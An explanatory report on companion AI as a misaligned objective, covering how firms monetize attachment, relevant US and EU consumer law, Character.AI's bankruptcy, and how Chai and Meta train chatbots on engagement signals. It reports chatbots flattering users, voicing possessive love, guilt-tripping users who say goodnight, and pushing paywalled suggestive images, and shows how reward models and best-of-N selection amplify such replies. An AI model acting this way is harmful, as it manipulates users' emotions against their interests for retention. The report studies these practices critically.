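# Monetized emotional attachment as a misaligned objective in companion AI

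## What companion AI is and what a misaligned objective means

Companion AI is conversational software that offers its user a lasting relationship with a character, which may act as a friend, mentor, relative or romantic partner. Companies that sell it usually earn more when people grow attached to the character and keep coming back. Many also use records of that behaviour, such as how long conversations run, to decide which version of the product to keep. A system can therefore score better on its maker's measurements by making people more attached, whether or not the attachment is good for them. Such a target is a misaligned objective, meaning that a system can score well on it by acting against its user's interests.

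### The product

A companion AI is built on a large language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. *Explaining companion chatbot* (Rijo, 2026) describes how companies add a persona, a memory store and a set of human-like cues to the model. The persona is a written description of the character's name, history, temperament and manner of speaking. The memory store is needed because a language model keeps nothing from one reply to the next beyond the text that the surrounding software sends it. In a typical design, when a user writes "I'm home", the software sends the model the persona, a few saved facts (the user had a job interview today), the recent conversation and the new message. The likely continuation is a question, in character, about the interview.

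Companion products also add humanlike cues. Court documents from a December 2024 case in Texas list those used by Character.AI: typing indicators, an occasional "um", pauses that imitate someone composing a message, and a voice with tone and inflection. Rijo observes that none of these improves the answer, but all of them make users more likely to mistake the output for a person's. Chen and Hiniker (2026), in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, also mention an app called Nika AI. After fifty exchanges in a conversation, its companions write a journal entry about how the conversation made them feel.

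Replika, which the company Luka launched in 2017, grew out of a model that its founder had trained on a dead friend's messages. Two former Google researchers started Character.AI, where users write the characters, in 2021. By May 2026 it had more than eighteen million characters and over twenty million monthly users. Chai, Talkie and PolyBuzz also offer large catalogues of characters. De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, puts Chai at 4 million users and Replika at 2.5 million. The largest reported figure, some 660 million for the Chinese service XiaoIce, comes from its operator, and Rijo notes that nobody has audited it.

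A general assistant such as ChatGPT runs on the same kind of model as a companion, but De Freitas distinguishes the two by their design. A companion gives empathetic replies rather than neutral ones, has no particular task to finish, and exists to support a long-term bond. In research that De Freitas reviews, Replika users rated their companion closer to them than every human relationship except a family member, while ChatGPT users placed the assistant below all of their human relationships. Still, people can use a general assistant for companionship, and some definitions include this. Linthicum (2026), in *AI Companions*, calls companionship "a mode of use, not only a product category", and Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025), in *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, count any AI system that provides companionship, whatever its designer intended. Those definitions are sensible for studying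 people, but this report studies incentives, so it uses "companion AI" only for purpose-built products, because a company that sells the relationship itself has the most to gain from deepening it.

### Attachment and its measurements

Attachment is an emotional bond in which a person seeks someone or something out for comfort and feels distress at losing it. De Freitas takes four markers of attachment from the psychology of infants and parents and finds signs of each among companion users. First, users keep the companion near. In an interview study of 14 Replika users, people talked to it daily and some left the app open while they worked. Second, they grieve at separation. Replika users expected to mourn their companion more than any other technology, though less than a pet. Third, they turn to it for relief when upset. Fourth, some seem to draw confidence from it to do things elsewhere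 in their lives, although De Freitas regards the evidence for this marker as the most tentative. De Freitas thinks attachment can be beneficial and wants to prevent only the dysfunctional kind.

Companies can log engagement, meaning measured use such as messages sent, session length or days active, but server logs don't record attachment. Companies can also compute retention, the share of users still active a given number of days after they started. If 1,000 people install an app and 200 of them open it thirty days later, thirty-day retention is 20%. For paying customers, companies usually track churn, the share who leave in a given period. Developers can also train a reward model, a second model that scores candidate replies, and use its scores to choose which reply the chatbot sends or to train the chatbot. Chai's developers built a reward model based on signs of engagement.

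Each of these can serve as a proxy, a measurable quantity that developers optimize in place of what matters. A proxy may work well for a while. Suppose a company wants chats to leave its users better off but cannot measure that, so it uses minutes per conversation instead. Let *q* be the minutes added by good conversation and *h* the minutes added by tactics that keep the user from leaving, such as a hurt reply to "goodnight". The proxy is *q* + *h*, and we assume the user's benefit is *q* − *h*. At the start, *q* is 10 and *h* is zero. The company then fixes the companion's memory so that it stops forgetting the name of the user's sister, and *q* rises to 20, doubling both minutes and benefit. But an evening holds only so much good conversation, so the next ten minutes have to come from *h*. The proxy rises to 30 while the benefit falls back to 10. A dashboard that displays only minutes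 shows the same ten-minute gain in both cases.

The early part of that story has a parallel in Liv4All, a personal agent described in *The Tool-to-Entity Threshold* (2026). Liv4All learns a person's preferences and social circle, so it does its tasks better the longer they use it. Its developers concede that this loop has much the same structure as the one on platforms that maximize engagement for its own sake.

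The benefit of companion AI is hard to measure directly, mostly because it arrives late. *Position* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a credit-assignment problem. Outcomes such as less regret or a better relationship appear weeks after a conversation, if anyone measures them at all, and it is hard to tell how much each reply contributed. Training therefore relies on signals that are plentiful and immediate. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (Denton, Davani and colleagues, 2026) identifies the weak point as the assumption that what people prefer in the moment reliably indicates what will benefit them over time, and uses companionship as one of its examples. Ratings and usage reflect a user's comfort immediately but barely reflect the long-run effect on their other relationships.

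### Two gaps

"Misaligned" can refer to two different failures, and arguments about companion apps often slide between them.

One kind of misalignment is commercial, a gap between what earns the company money and what the user wants. Anderson and colleagues point out that a company that charges by use or sets retention targets gains from every further conversation, including those the user would have been better off without. If a lonely student makes friends in the spring and cancels the subscription, the student has got what they wanted but the company has lost a customer. This gap can exist even when the engineers have made no mistakes. In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission, the main US consumer-protection agency, opened an inquiry into companion products. Its *Resolution Directing Use of Compulsory Process to Collect Information from Companies* lists how companies "monetize user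 engagement" as the first topic to study.

The other gap arises in training, between what the company intends and what the trained model does. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out how Anthropic's models should behave, warns that a model's behaviour may not always match the document. Knox and colleagues describe an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew after the model began to flatter users, validate their doubts and fuel their anger, in ways the company said it had not intended. They also describe a 2023 conversation in which Microsoft's Bing chatbot told the reporter Kevin Roose that he was not happily married and was in love with the chatbot. Bing was a search product, and it is hard to see what Microsoft stood to gain from this. Knox and colleagues suggest that such possessive behaviour could come from jealous posts and melodramatic fiction in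 a model's training data.

So a companion's clinging behaviour does not by itself prove that the company intended to retain customers this way. The distinction also matters for remedies. A company could close the training gap completely, so that its model did exactly what the company intended, and still intend to maximize the minutes people spend with it. Another company could have no financial interest in long sessions and release a possessive chatbot by accident. The difficult cases are in between, where a behaviour that nobody designed raises retention and the company has little reason to look for it.

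### Ordinary commerce, and where it stops

There is a good argument that most of this needs no special explanation. Businesses sell things that people value, people come back to what they like, and few would say that a café exploits its regulars. Chen and Hiniker, who sharply criticize companion apps, still describe the companies as seeking to profit "by providing users with a product they value". They place the apps in a long line of businesses, including dating services, that make money from the wish for intimacy. Denton and colleagues accept that companions can meet a need for connection and ease isolation, and Linthicum treats the net effect on individuals and society as an open empirical question. An outsider ought to have a strong reason to overrule an adult who is satisfied with their companion app.

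Herrine writes in *Unfairness, Reconstructed* that American officials of both parties also spent four decades treating informed consumer choice as the whole purpose of consumer protection, on the theory that well-informed buyers in competitive markets protect themselves. Herrine describes a more recent shift towards sector-wide rules and cases against market leaders.

Heavy use of a companion AI is not evidence that it harms or satisfies its users. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) notes that time spent and frequency of use may indicate a successful consumer product without showing whether the use displaces human contact that would have done the person more good. Telling a companion that serves its users from one that traps them requires evidence beyond usage figures.

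A workable test for a misaligned objective is whether the system gains revenue or a higher training score from conduct that the user would reject if they thought about it calmly and knew its purpose. Knox and colleagues illustrate the underlying distinction with a smoker who wants a cigarette now but also wants to quit. Giving them the cigarette satisfies the immediate desire and defeats the considered one. Askell and colleagues apply a similar standard to dependence, accepting the forms that a person "would endorse on reflection". A companion that remembers a user's job interview easily passes this test. Most users would probably object to one that says it is lonely at bedtime if they knew it did so to prolong the conversation.

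Most companion AI practices probably can't be classed as misaligned for every user, because whether someone would endorse a practice on reflection depends on the person. Character.AI has a character called "possessive boyfriend", for example, and someone who picks it for a story has asked for the jealousy. Reflection is also hard to observe, and a deeply attached user may defend the companion because of that attachment. The usable evidence is indirect: whether people later regret the time or money they spent, what limits they set for themselves in advance, and whether they still accept a practice after someone explains it to them.

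### Two older comparisons

Companion apps are too new to have much regulatory history, but loot boxes and dark patterns raise the same question, and governments have already tried remedies for them whose results others can examine. A loot box is a video game purchase whose contents depend on chance and are more often common items than rare ones. A dark pattern is a design that steers users into choices that serve the seller and that they would not otherwise make, such as a subscription that takes one click to start and a dozen to cancel. Chen and Hiniker give the example of dating apps that sent "someone likes you" teasers to draw people back or sell them a subscription. Match Group, which used the practice, is now under a permanent FTC order. Chen and Hiniker propose the term "relationship-based deceptive pattern" for designs that work through people's impulse to build and maintain relationships.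 In all of these cases, the seller may profit from conduct that buyers would reject on reflection. Regulators can count loot box purchases and photograph cancellation screens, but a companion's hold on its user may be spread through months of conversation.

### What the law asks

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices", which are two separate charges. A deceptive practice, under the FTC's standard, involves a representation, omission or practice that is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances. If the practice targets a particular group, the FTC considers a reasonable member of that group instead. The misleading point must also be material, meaning likely to affect what the consumer does or decides about the product. A companion that falsely presents itself as a licensed therapist easily fits this definition.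 "I missed you" is harder to classify as deceptive, because a reasonable adult may well know that software produced it, though a reasonable thirteen-year-old may not.

A practice can be unfair without involving any falsehood. Under the test Congress wrote into the statute in 1994 (available on GovInfo), a practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, they cannot reasonably avoid that injury, and benefits to consumers or to competition do not outweigh it. The FTC had set out the same conditions in a 1980 policy statement, which remains the fullest account of what they mean. Substantial injury usually means financial harm or a risk to health or safety, and a small harm to many people can qualify. Emotional harm ordinarily does not, though a footnote leaves room for extreme cases with clearly demonstrable tangible injury and compares them to debt collectors'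 harassing late-night phone calls.

Avoidability looks like the harder condition to meet for companion apps, since anyone can close an app. The FTC expects buyers to look after themselves and says it does not bring cases to second-guess their decisions. It steps in when a seller creates or exploits an obstacle to free choice, such as by promoting fraudulent cures to cancer patients. In another footnote, it cites a case against the Arthur Murray dance studios, where teams of salesmen used emotional pressure and would not let a customer leave the room until they had a signature. A chatbot that begs its user to stay applies similar emotional pressure, although the user can still close the app.

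European law on unfair commercial practices focuses on the consumer's decision rather than on injury. Under Article 5 of the European Union's *Directive 2005/29/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2005), a commercial practice is unfair if it falls short of professional diligence and materially distorts, or is likely to materially distort, the economic behaviour of the average consumer it reaches. Professional diligence is the skill and care that consumers may reasonably expect of a trader. A practice materially distorts behaviour if it impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision appreciably enough that they take a "transactional decision" they would not have taken otherwise. If a practice is likely to distort only the behaviour of people who are especially vulnerable through infirmity, age or credulity, and the trader could have foreseen this, the practice is judged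 by its effect on the average member of that group. Better Regulation's *Article 5 Prohibition of unfair commercial practices* reproduces this rule, which is in the article's third paragraph. The rules apply before, during and after a sale, and the European Commission's *Unfair commercial practices directive* lists aggressive marketing techniques among the practices they cover.

This is closer to the test of reflection than the American unfairness standard is, because it compares what people did with what they would have done without the pressure, and it requires no proof of injury. How far it covers companion apps depends on how broadly a regulator interprets "transactional". Renewing a subscription plainly counts, but it is debatable whether another hour of free conversation does, and most people who use these apps pay nothing.

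## How attachment is turned into revenue

Fewer than 5% of companion app users subscribe, according to research by the ad-quality firm Deepsee.io that Rijo cites. A company can try to keep subscribers for longer, sell them extras, or make money from non-subscribers. Each approach rewards different behaviour, and long conversations are profitable under some approaches but lose money under others.

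### What a subscriber is worth

Character.AI charges $9.99 a month for a plan with extras such as voice calls. That plan was its main source of revenue in 2025, according to PYMNTS's *Character.AI Explores Sale or New Funding Amid Rising Costs*. The fee is the same however many messages a subscriber sends, so the company's income from each subscriber depends on how many months they stay.

A common estimate of a customer's value is the monthly margin (the fee minus the cost of serving that customer) divided by the monthly churn (the share of subscribers who leave). Dividing by churn multiplies the margin by the expected length of stay. If a fifth of subscribers leave each month, the average subscriber stays for five months (1 ÷ 0.2), so the estimate is five times the monthly margin.

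To illustrate with invented costs, suppose the app store takes 30% of a $9.99 monthly fee and the company spends $2 a month on computing for each subscriber, which leaves about $5. At 20% monthly churn, a subscriber is worth about $25. If users grow more attached and churn falls to 10%, the value doubles to about $50. To get the same result by raising the price, with churn still at 20%, the company would have to charge about $17 a month and lose no subscribers because of the increase.

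A subscriber who talks to the companion for hours every day might use $9 of computing a month. After the store's cut, the company would lose $2 a month on this person, or $10 over their stay at 20% monthly churn and $20 at 10%. A stronger bond would increase the loss by keeping them subscribed longer. A flat fee therefore rewards a lasting bond more than a high message count, and the ideal customer is fond enough of the companion to keep paying for years but doesn't write to it much.

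The example leaves out the cost of recruiting subscribers and assumes that people cancel at a steady rate, though new subscribers are often the most likely to leave. A company may still push for more messages if the people who chat most also stay longest. Computing can also get cheaper. If the heavy user's computing cost fell from $9 to $3 a month, the company would earn $4 a month from them and would no longer have a financial reason to discourage long evening chats.

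AI companion apps find it hard to keep users for long. According to DatingNews, the analytics firm Sensor Tower found in 2026 that dating apps are better than AI companions at keeping new users early on.

### Selling closeness

Some companies sell a closer relationship as an upgrade. *The Limits of Artificial Companionship* (Figueroa, 2026) describes researcher Claire Boine's test of Replika. Boine had set the app to friendship mode, but within three minutes of the download, and after only sixteen messages, it sent a message that began "I miss you" and offered a selfie. It then showed a blurred, sexually suggestive picture and invited Boine to subscribe to see it clearly.

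Other companies charge for memory. *Playing Games with My Heart* (Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) audited five popular companion apps in November 2025. In one of them, Paradot, a user who clicked to see the companion's new memories got an offer to upgrade instead.

An upgrade like the selfie earns money from a strong feeling at one moment, so it can be profitable even if the user cancels a month later. Memory earns money over a longer period. The more a companion has stored about someone, the more that person loses by leaving, so memory can both justify a higher price and reduce churn. Companies also have an innocent reason to charge for it, because drawing on more memories means sending more text to the model with each message, which costs more.

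### Selling messages and coins

A company can also limit free messages. Seewa AI, a small companion site, gives non-paying users ten messages a day, according to The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Meet the developers cashing in on AI intimacy* (2026). The limit earns money when someone wants another reply enough to pay for it. It also caps what each free user can cost the company, so it appeals even to developers with no interest in users' attachment.

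All five apps that Rauh and colleagues audited have a virtual currency, which users spend on items for the character or on more and better generated content. Unlike a subscription, currency purchases may have no upper limit. Figueroa mentions a man who paid $10,000 for extras in a virtual-girlfriend app, which is equivalent to more than eighty years of a $9.99 monthly plan.

Rauh and colleagues point out that virtual currency obscures how much real money a person has spent. It also tends to leave a small balance in the account, which gives the user a reason to come back. Replika, Linky and Paradot give users currency the first time they open the app each day. The system therefore rewards daily visits and impulse purchases more than long subscriptions.

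Emotional attachment can be lucrative. Linky's developers took in about $700,000 from in-app purchases in one month, according to Sensor Tower figures reported by Indicator. In games, a small group of players often accounts for much of the revenue from in-app purchases, but a monthly total isn't enough to tell whether the same is true of Linky.

### Advertising around the chat and inside it

Advertising earns money from the 95% who don't subscribe. HiWaifu, another of the audited apps, plays a full-screen video advertisement that users cannot skip every time they open a chat. Ten quick visits therefore show ten times as many advertisements as one two-hour conversation, so the company gains most from users who check in constantly. Advertisements that appear at intervals during a chat would reward long sessions instead.

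A newer kind of advertising appears in the conversation itself, and Rijo describes a small industry that supplies it. Kontext, which places ads in AI apps based on context, raised $10 million in April 2025. The ad exchange PubMatic began sending buyers to that ad space in December 2025, and the ad company Taboola opened its own system to outside chatbot developers in June 2026.

Figueroa explains why advertising could work differently in a companion. A user who says they are stressed might get a recommendation for a mindfulness app, in the same warm tone the companion uses to ask about their day. Advertisers normally have to infer what a person wants from scattered data, but this user has told the companion directly. The user also came for reassurance, so they may not be on guard against a sales pitch. Under this model, users who confide the most are the most valuable, even if they don't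 stay especially long.

Article 7 of the European directive on unfair commercial practices already treats hidden commercial intent as misleading where it is likely to change a consumer's decision, and Figueroa thinks the article provides a strong basis for scrutinizing such advertisements. A clear "sponsored" label might satisfy that rule, but it would not address Figueroa's broader objection that selling does not belong in an exchange people enter for care or company.

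Warnings about conversational advertising in companion apps are so far mostly about the future. Figueroa wrote in 2026 that these apps had not yet fully or explicitly adopted it, although OpenAI had begun to test advertisements in ChatGPT. Rijo reports that the research firm EMARKETER expects more than 80% of US spending on AI advertising in 2026 to go to placements beside AI content rather than inside chats.

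Advertisers also have reasons to hesitate. EMARKETER's *AI companions present big potential—but bigger risks—to advertisers* cites a "high-trust, personalized environment" as the attraction but presents the risks as greater. Deepsee.io flags companion apps as a high risk for brands. It examined 4,346 of them and found that 60% had age ratings that made them accessible to minors, according to PPC Land.

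### What the chats are worth

Conversations can be valuable to companies as AI training data, even without advertisements. Brigham, Qin and Kohno (2026), in *Examining Risks in the AI Companion Application Ecosystem*, tested 30 apps and found privacy policies for 27. Nine policies stated explicitly that the company would train AI models on what users write or upload, and another fourteen used vague wording such as "improving our services". Only Grok's policies let users refuse training and keep using the service.

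Some companies give users coins for further personal details, as Linky did when users uploaded photos or supplied their height, weight and occupation. Character.AI reported sharing six types of data to track people across other companies' apps and websites, more than any other app in one App Store sample. In an earlier review of romantic chatbots, the Mozilla Foundation found that all but one might share or sell personal data, though that count included apps whose policies did not rule this out.

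All of this gives companies a reason to encourage disclosure. A user who writes three paragraphs about a divorce gives the company more usable data than one who plays word games for an hour. But a policy that permits a use of data does not show that the company makes money from it, and these studies do not estimate how much users' conversations are worth.

### The size of the market

The most detailed market figures come from the app analytics firm Appfigures, which gave them to the news site TechCrunch in August 2025. Rijo reports that Appfigures counted 337 companion apps with revenue, 128 of them new that year. By July 2025, the apps had been downloaded roughly 220 million times and consumers had spent $221 million on them. Revenue in the first half of 2025 was $82 million, 64% more than a year earlier, and revenue per download rose from $0.52 in 2024 to $1.18.

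The top 10% of companion apps take 89% of the revenue. If that share held for the first half of 2025, about 34 apps earned a combined $73 million, while the other 300 averaged around $5,000 a month each.

The 2026 figures are much higher. In the first half of the year, 214 romantic and adult apps alone earned $162.8 million. PYMNTS's *Character.ai Bankruptcy Exposes the High Cost of AI Companionship* (2026) reports that all companion apps earned $150 million in mobile revenue in the first quarter, more than twelve times as much as in the same quarter of 2023.

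Estimates of the companion sector's revenue depend heavily on what they include. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, estimated that the UK's sector generated about £1.3 billion in 2024. That is several times what Appfigures says consumers had ever spent on companion apps worldwide, so the institute must have measured something much broader than app store purchases. The evidence for rapid growth is better than for any particular total.

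### Small developers

In June 2026, The Bureau of Investigative Journalism published interviews with four people who had built their own companion or roleplay platforms. One of them, Noé Campo, made Seewa AI alone in Paris in three weeks. It had nearly 400 users and earned roughly $100 a month, about what it would earn if eight users (2%) paid for the cheaper of its two plans, at $12.49 a month.

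Campo told the Bureau that "the game is to restrict as much free usage as possible." Users can design a character's body for free but reach a paywall when they click "create". If someone stops replying for several days, an automated system emails them a message based on their last conversation. Campo gave the example "I miss you, is your boss still annoying you?" The site told users that their conversations were encrypted and private, but Campo could read all of them.

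The email costs almost nothing to send, and each subscriber it brings back pays several more months of fees. The email also depends on the earlier disclosure about the boss. Seewa earns so little that its practices are weak evidence of what works commercially, but they show how easily one person can build a system like this.

Another developer, Dennis Colley, gives all HereHaven users unlimited messages and charges for longer replies, more personas and several simultaneous chats with one character. Minh Luong has sold his platform, OpenCharacter, which he says now has 100,000 users. The average user spent about half an hour a day on it, and the top 1% spent three to four hours. Luong said that "all the incentives are there" to design apps that take up more of people's time.

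Rudolf Fancsiki, who runs a roleplay app from Romania with his wife, said that a developer who cared only about money would drop all guardrails. He also said that stronger age checks would drive users away. These are four people's accounts of their own businesses, but they describe the financial pressure firsthand. Some also had an extra source of customers, because Character.AI had restricted teenagers' access in 2025 and small developers recruited departing users on Reddit.

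### Character.AI runs out of money

Character.AI had the kind of engagement those developers wanted. In February 2025 it had 20 million monthly users, and that summer its revenue was running at about $30 million a year, PYMNTS reported. That is about $2.5 million a month, or 12.5 cents per user. Even if all of it had come from $9.99 monthly subscriptions, only about 250,000 people, or 1.25% of users, would have been paying. The company hoped to reach an annual rate of $50 million by the end of the year and was already talking to possible buyers.

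On October 12, 2026, Character.AI filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, which lets a company keep operating under court supervision. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds." It kept billing subscribers and promised to keep the service running during the sale, but warned that it would shut the platform down if it received no suitable bid.

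Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) relays figures that the news site 404 Media reported from a court declaration by Character.AI's chief executive, Colin Adams. The company spent $13.8 million a month on computing in 2024 and $10 million a month in 2025. From January to August 2026 it spent $56.1 million on computing, or about $7 million a month, and $19.7 million on staff. Subscription revenue never exceeded $2.8 million a month, and total revenue peaked at $5.3 million a month. By August the company was losing $8–9 million a month, which it described as an improvement.

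The lawsuits over harm to young users added to these costs, but the company says its business would have been unsustainable even without them, according to Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*. In all three years, the computing bill alone was larger than the company's revenue in its best month. In 2025 it spent about 50 cents a month on computing for each user and took in about a quarter of that. To cover the computing from $9.99 subscriptions, it would have needed a million subscribers, or 5% of its users, before app store fees.

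### The auction

Disney made the first offer, $20 million for a permanent, non-exclusive licence to some of Character.AI's intellectual property, CBS News reported in *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026). The court approved rules for an auction on November 4. Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, a company founded in Delaware the day before Character.AI chose its bid, made a separate opening bid of $10 million for the consumer app and its user data. The judge insisted on knowing who was behind the company, and Character.AI named the New York investment firm Octave Advisors, Harrison Dupré reported in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (2026).

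Smirks and Pangs won the bankruptcy auction for Character.ai's app on December 1. It offered $24.7 million in cash, plus other consideration that brought the total above $32 million, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business* (2026). Disney won its licence. Investors had valued all of Character.ai at $1 billion in 2023, and the winning bid for the app equals about six months of the app's peak revenue.

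The sale is not final. The court moved the hearing from December 3 and 4 to December 7 and 8, 2026, and had not ruled as of December 5. If the judge approves, the company expects to complete both deals around the end of the month.

The auction also offered users' private chats for sale as part of a package of assets, according to Jones (2026) in *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data*, and dozens of state attorneys general have objected to their transfer. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company denies that it is selling data to a data buyer. It says adults' chat histories will move with the platform so they can continue without interruption, and that the buyer will not receive the accounts of anyone under 18. By this account, the histories matter mainly for retention, because users would have much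 less reason to stay with a companion that had forgotten them.

### Engagement without profit

Millions of people talked to Character.AI's characters every month, and most of those conversations cost the company money. This counts against the simple idea that attached users make a company rich. But Character.AI is a single case, and an unusual one, because its founders left for Google in 2024 in a licensing deal worth roughly $2.7 billion.

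Despite its losses, the company still had an incentive to earn more from each user. It first cut its spending per conversation by renting cheaper computing and adapting openly available models instead of building its own. It also cut staff, introduced advertisements in mid-2025 and added in-app purchases in early 2026. Since subscriptions never brought in more than $2.8 million a month, at least $2.5 million of the $5.3 million in its best month must have come from other sources. So more aggressive monetization probably raised revenue, but by far less than the company needed.

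Koebler argues that Meta and Google can subsidize AI products with advertising revenue from their other businesses, an option that Character.AI did not have. Such a company can lose money on heavy users for years if its AI products keep people on its other services.

The new owner of Character.AI would have less time, because its $24.7 million in cash equals about three months of losses at the August rate. According to the *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), the company is seeking to sell its assets free of existing claims as far as the law allows. That could spare the buyer some legal costs, but it would still have to pay for computing. Smirks and Pangs says it will maintain the platform's safety standards, but unless it can run the characters far more cheaply, it will need either fewer free users or more money from the users who stay.

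## How engagement signals train the model

A company can try to keep users longer by changing how its character talks. It can record which replies kept people in the conversation, then use those records to choose later replies or train the model. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023), by researchers at Chai, is the clearest published account. It describes each step and reports a test of the result on users of Chai's app. The language model they used is long out of date, but newer systems still use most of the same steps.

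### Chai's method

Irvine and colleagues began with a number to raise. They chose mean conversation length (MCL), the average number of messages a user sends in a session:

MCL = (|C₁| + |C₂| + … + |Cₙ|) ÷ n

Here |C₁| is the number of user messages in the first session and n is the number of sessions. If three people send 4, 10 and 40 messages, the mean is 18.

Real conversations vary so much in length that this average is unstable. Of the 531,044 conversations the app recorded on October 25, 2022, half had ten messages or fewer, but 1.2%, or about 6,400, had more than 500. The researchers reasonably left out every conversation longer than 100 messages to keep a few enormous ones from skewing the result, so the published gains in length don't include the app's longest conversations. The data also spike at 70 messages, the daily limit for people who didn't pay, so longer conversations would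 have brought more free users to the paywall.

A reward model needs examples of good and bad replies. Chai took its labels from users' behaviour, which avoided the expense of paying people to judge millions of replies. Under the continuation label, a reply counts as engaging if the user sends at least K more messages after it. When K is 1, any reply the user answers counts as a success, so the last reply in every conversation counts as a failure.

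This label counts a graceful ending as a failure. Suppose a user writes "I'm off to bed." If the companion replies "Sleep well" and the user puts the phone down, the reply scores 0. If it replies "You always leave when I need you" and the user writes back to apologize, the reply scores 1. The score is the same whether the user stays out of guilt or for fun. Chai got its best results with K set to 2, but this doesn't remove the problem, because a reply that makes the user feel guilty still scores 1 if the user sends two messages.

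The researchers then trained a small language model, GPT-2, on up to 24 million labelled replies. Its output is an estimate of the probability that a reply is engaging, given the conversation so far:

R(reply) = P(engaging | reply, conversation so far)

Every tenfold increase in training data added about 11 percentage points to the gain in conversation length, and the gains had not levelled off. An app with more users can therefore build a stronger reward model.

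Chai used these scores for best-of-N selection. When a user sends a message, the chatbot drafts N replies, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the one with the highest score. The chatbot itself does not change. Going from 4 drafts to 16 made conversations about 14% longer, but doubling the number of drafts doubles the computation required, so Chai stayed with 4.

### Longer conversations and returning users

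Chai measured the effect with A/B tests, which assign users at random to different versions of a product and compare their behavior. The tests of conversation length usually ran for twelve hours. To measure retention, the researchers followed groups of at least 10,000 new users for thirty days.

The paper's abstract reports a gain in conversation length of up to 70%, but the largest gain in its results section is 54%, and part of that came from switching to a different chatbot. Retention after thirty days rose by as much as 30.3% in relative terms. If 10 out of 100 users would otherwise have been active on day thirty, about 13 would be active with the reward model. Chai did not publish the actual retention rates.

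The thirty-day test also compared two labels. One, the retry label, marks a reply as a failure if a Chai user pressed a button to get a different one.

| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in day-30 retention |
|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not ask for another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The retry label barely lengthened conversations but raised retention twice as much as the continuation label did. Each retention figure has a margin of error of about 4.5 percentage points, so the difference is probably not due to chance, though it comes from a single experiment. People seem to have come back mainly because they got fewer bad replies, and less because the app kept them talking.

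This fits poorly with the theory that companion apps have to be clingy to retain users. A company that depends on monthly subscriptions would do better to fix bad replies than to prolong conversations. But the combined label, which partly rewards keeping the user talking, performed best. A guilt-inducing reply satisfies both parts of that label as long as the user answers instead of pressing the button.

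Chai also asked users for star ratings on 5% of replies, but 84% of the ratings were the maximum of four stars. Reward models trained on the ratings lengthened conversations by less than 10%. Irvine and colleagues did not report what the selected replies said or whether the longer conversations benefited users.

### How selection multiplies a rare reply

Suppose that 5% of a chatbot's draft replies to a goodbye are guilt-inducing, and that the reward model always ranks those highest. If the chatbot writes one draft, 5% of goodbyes get a guilt-inducing reply. If it writes four and sends the top-ranked one, the reply is harmless only when all four drafts are harmless. That has a probability of 0.95⁴, or about 81%, so about 19% of goodbyes get a guilt-inducing reply. With sixteen drafts, the figure is about 56%. This increase can happen without anyone at the company asking for guilt-inducing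 replies or knowing that the chatbot writes them.

A real reward model would be less consistent than this. Selection also can't produce anything the chatbot never drafts. If only one draft in a thousand were guilt-inducing, best-of-4 would pick one about 0.4% of the time.

Training can remove that limit. A company could train the chatbot on the selected replies until its ordinary drafts look like them, then repeat the process. With four drafts per reply, the share of guilt-inducing replies would rise from 5% to 19% after one round, 56% after two and 96% after three. Real training is slower, because developers mix in other data and limit how far the model can move in each round. But a consistent preference in the reward model would push the chatbot in the same direction each round. Irvine and colleagues planned a similar "data fly-wheel," in which new conversations would retrain the chatbot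 and the reward model in turn.

### Newer training systems

Chai kept using its reward model in later products. In *Blending Is All You Need*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2024) had three small chatbots take turns at random within a conversation, and the reward model chose among each one's drafts. The mixture retained more users than OpenAI's much larger GPT-3.5. Lu and colleagues conceded that retention "may not perfectly align with the metrics that are of true interest" and proposed time spent on the app as an alternative.

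By 2025 the company was also training its chatbots directly. In a press release published by WFMJ, *CHAI AI the research lab has now trained a social LLM*, Chai lists best-of-N alongside several methods that adjust the chatbot itself using "real human preference signals". It credits these methods with higher day-30 retention. Chai Research's *AI Post Training* describes the company's models as "optimizing for user retention", and its *Applied Research* links better AI to "monetization and engagement". These pages are as much advertising as research, and they don't specify which user behaviour now counts as a preference.

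Meta has published a much fuller account, *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), which describes fifteen versions of the model behind the AI characters that people create on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The stated goal was to increase the breadth and depth of engagement. Breadth is the average share of days in a test period on which a user was active, so someone who chats on three days out of seven scores 3/7. Depth is the average amount of engagement among people who used the characters at all.

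Depth can rise even when nobody talks more. Suppose eight people chat for 10 minutes each and two chat for an hour each, an average of 20 minutes. If four of the light users quit, the average rises to about 27. Breadth would fall in that case, so it is worth reporting both. In week-long A/B tests, seven of the eight versions that Meta released after the public launch improved both measures. The largest gains were 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth.

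Meta took its main reward from trained annotators, who compared pairs of replies and chose the more engaging one, whereas Chai had used its users' behaviour. Meta also built models to predict whether a user would answer within ten minutes or give a thumbs-up, but used them only to help choose training examples. Nie and colleagues considered them too easy to exploit in reinforcement learning, in which the model being trained generates replies, receives scores for them and becomes more likely to produce replies that score highly. They noticed, for instance, that users often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common.

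Annotators are probably safer judges than users in one respect, because they have no relationship with the character. Someone paid to rate the line "You always leave when I need you" has no reason to apologize to the character. But Meta still asked its annotators which reply was more engaging and used engagement to test each version.

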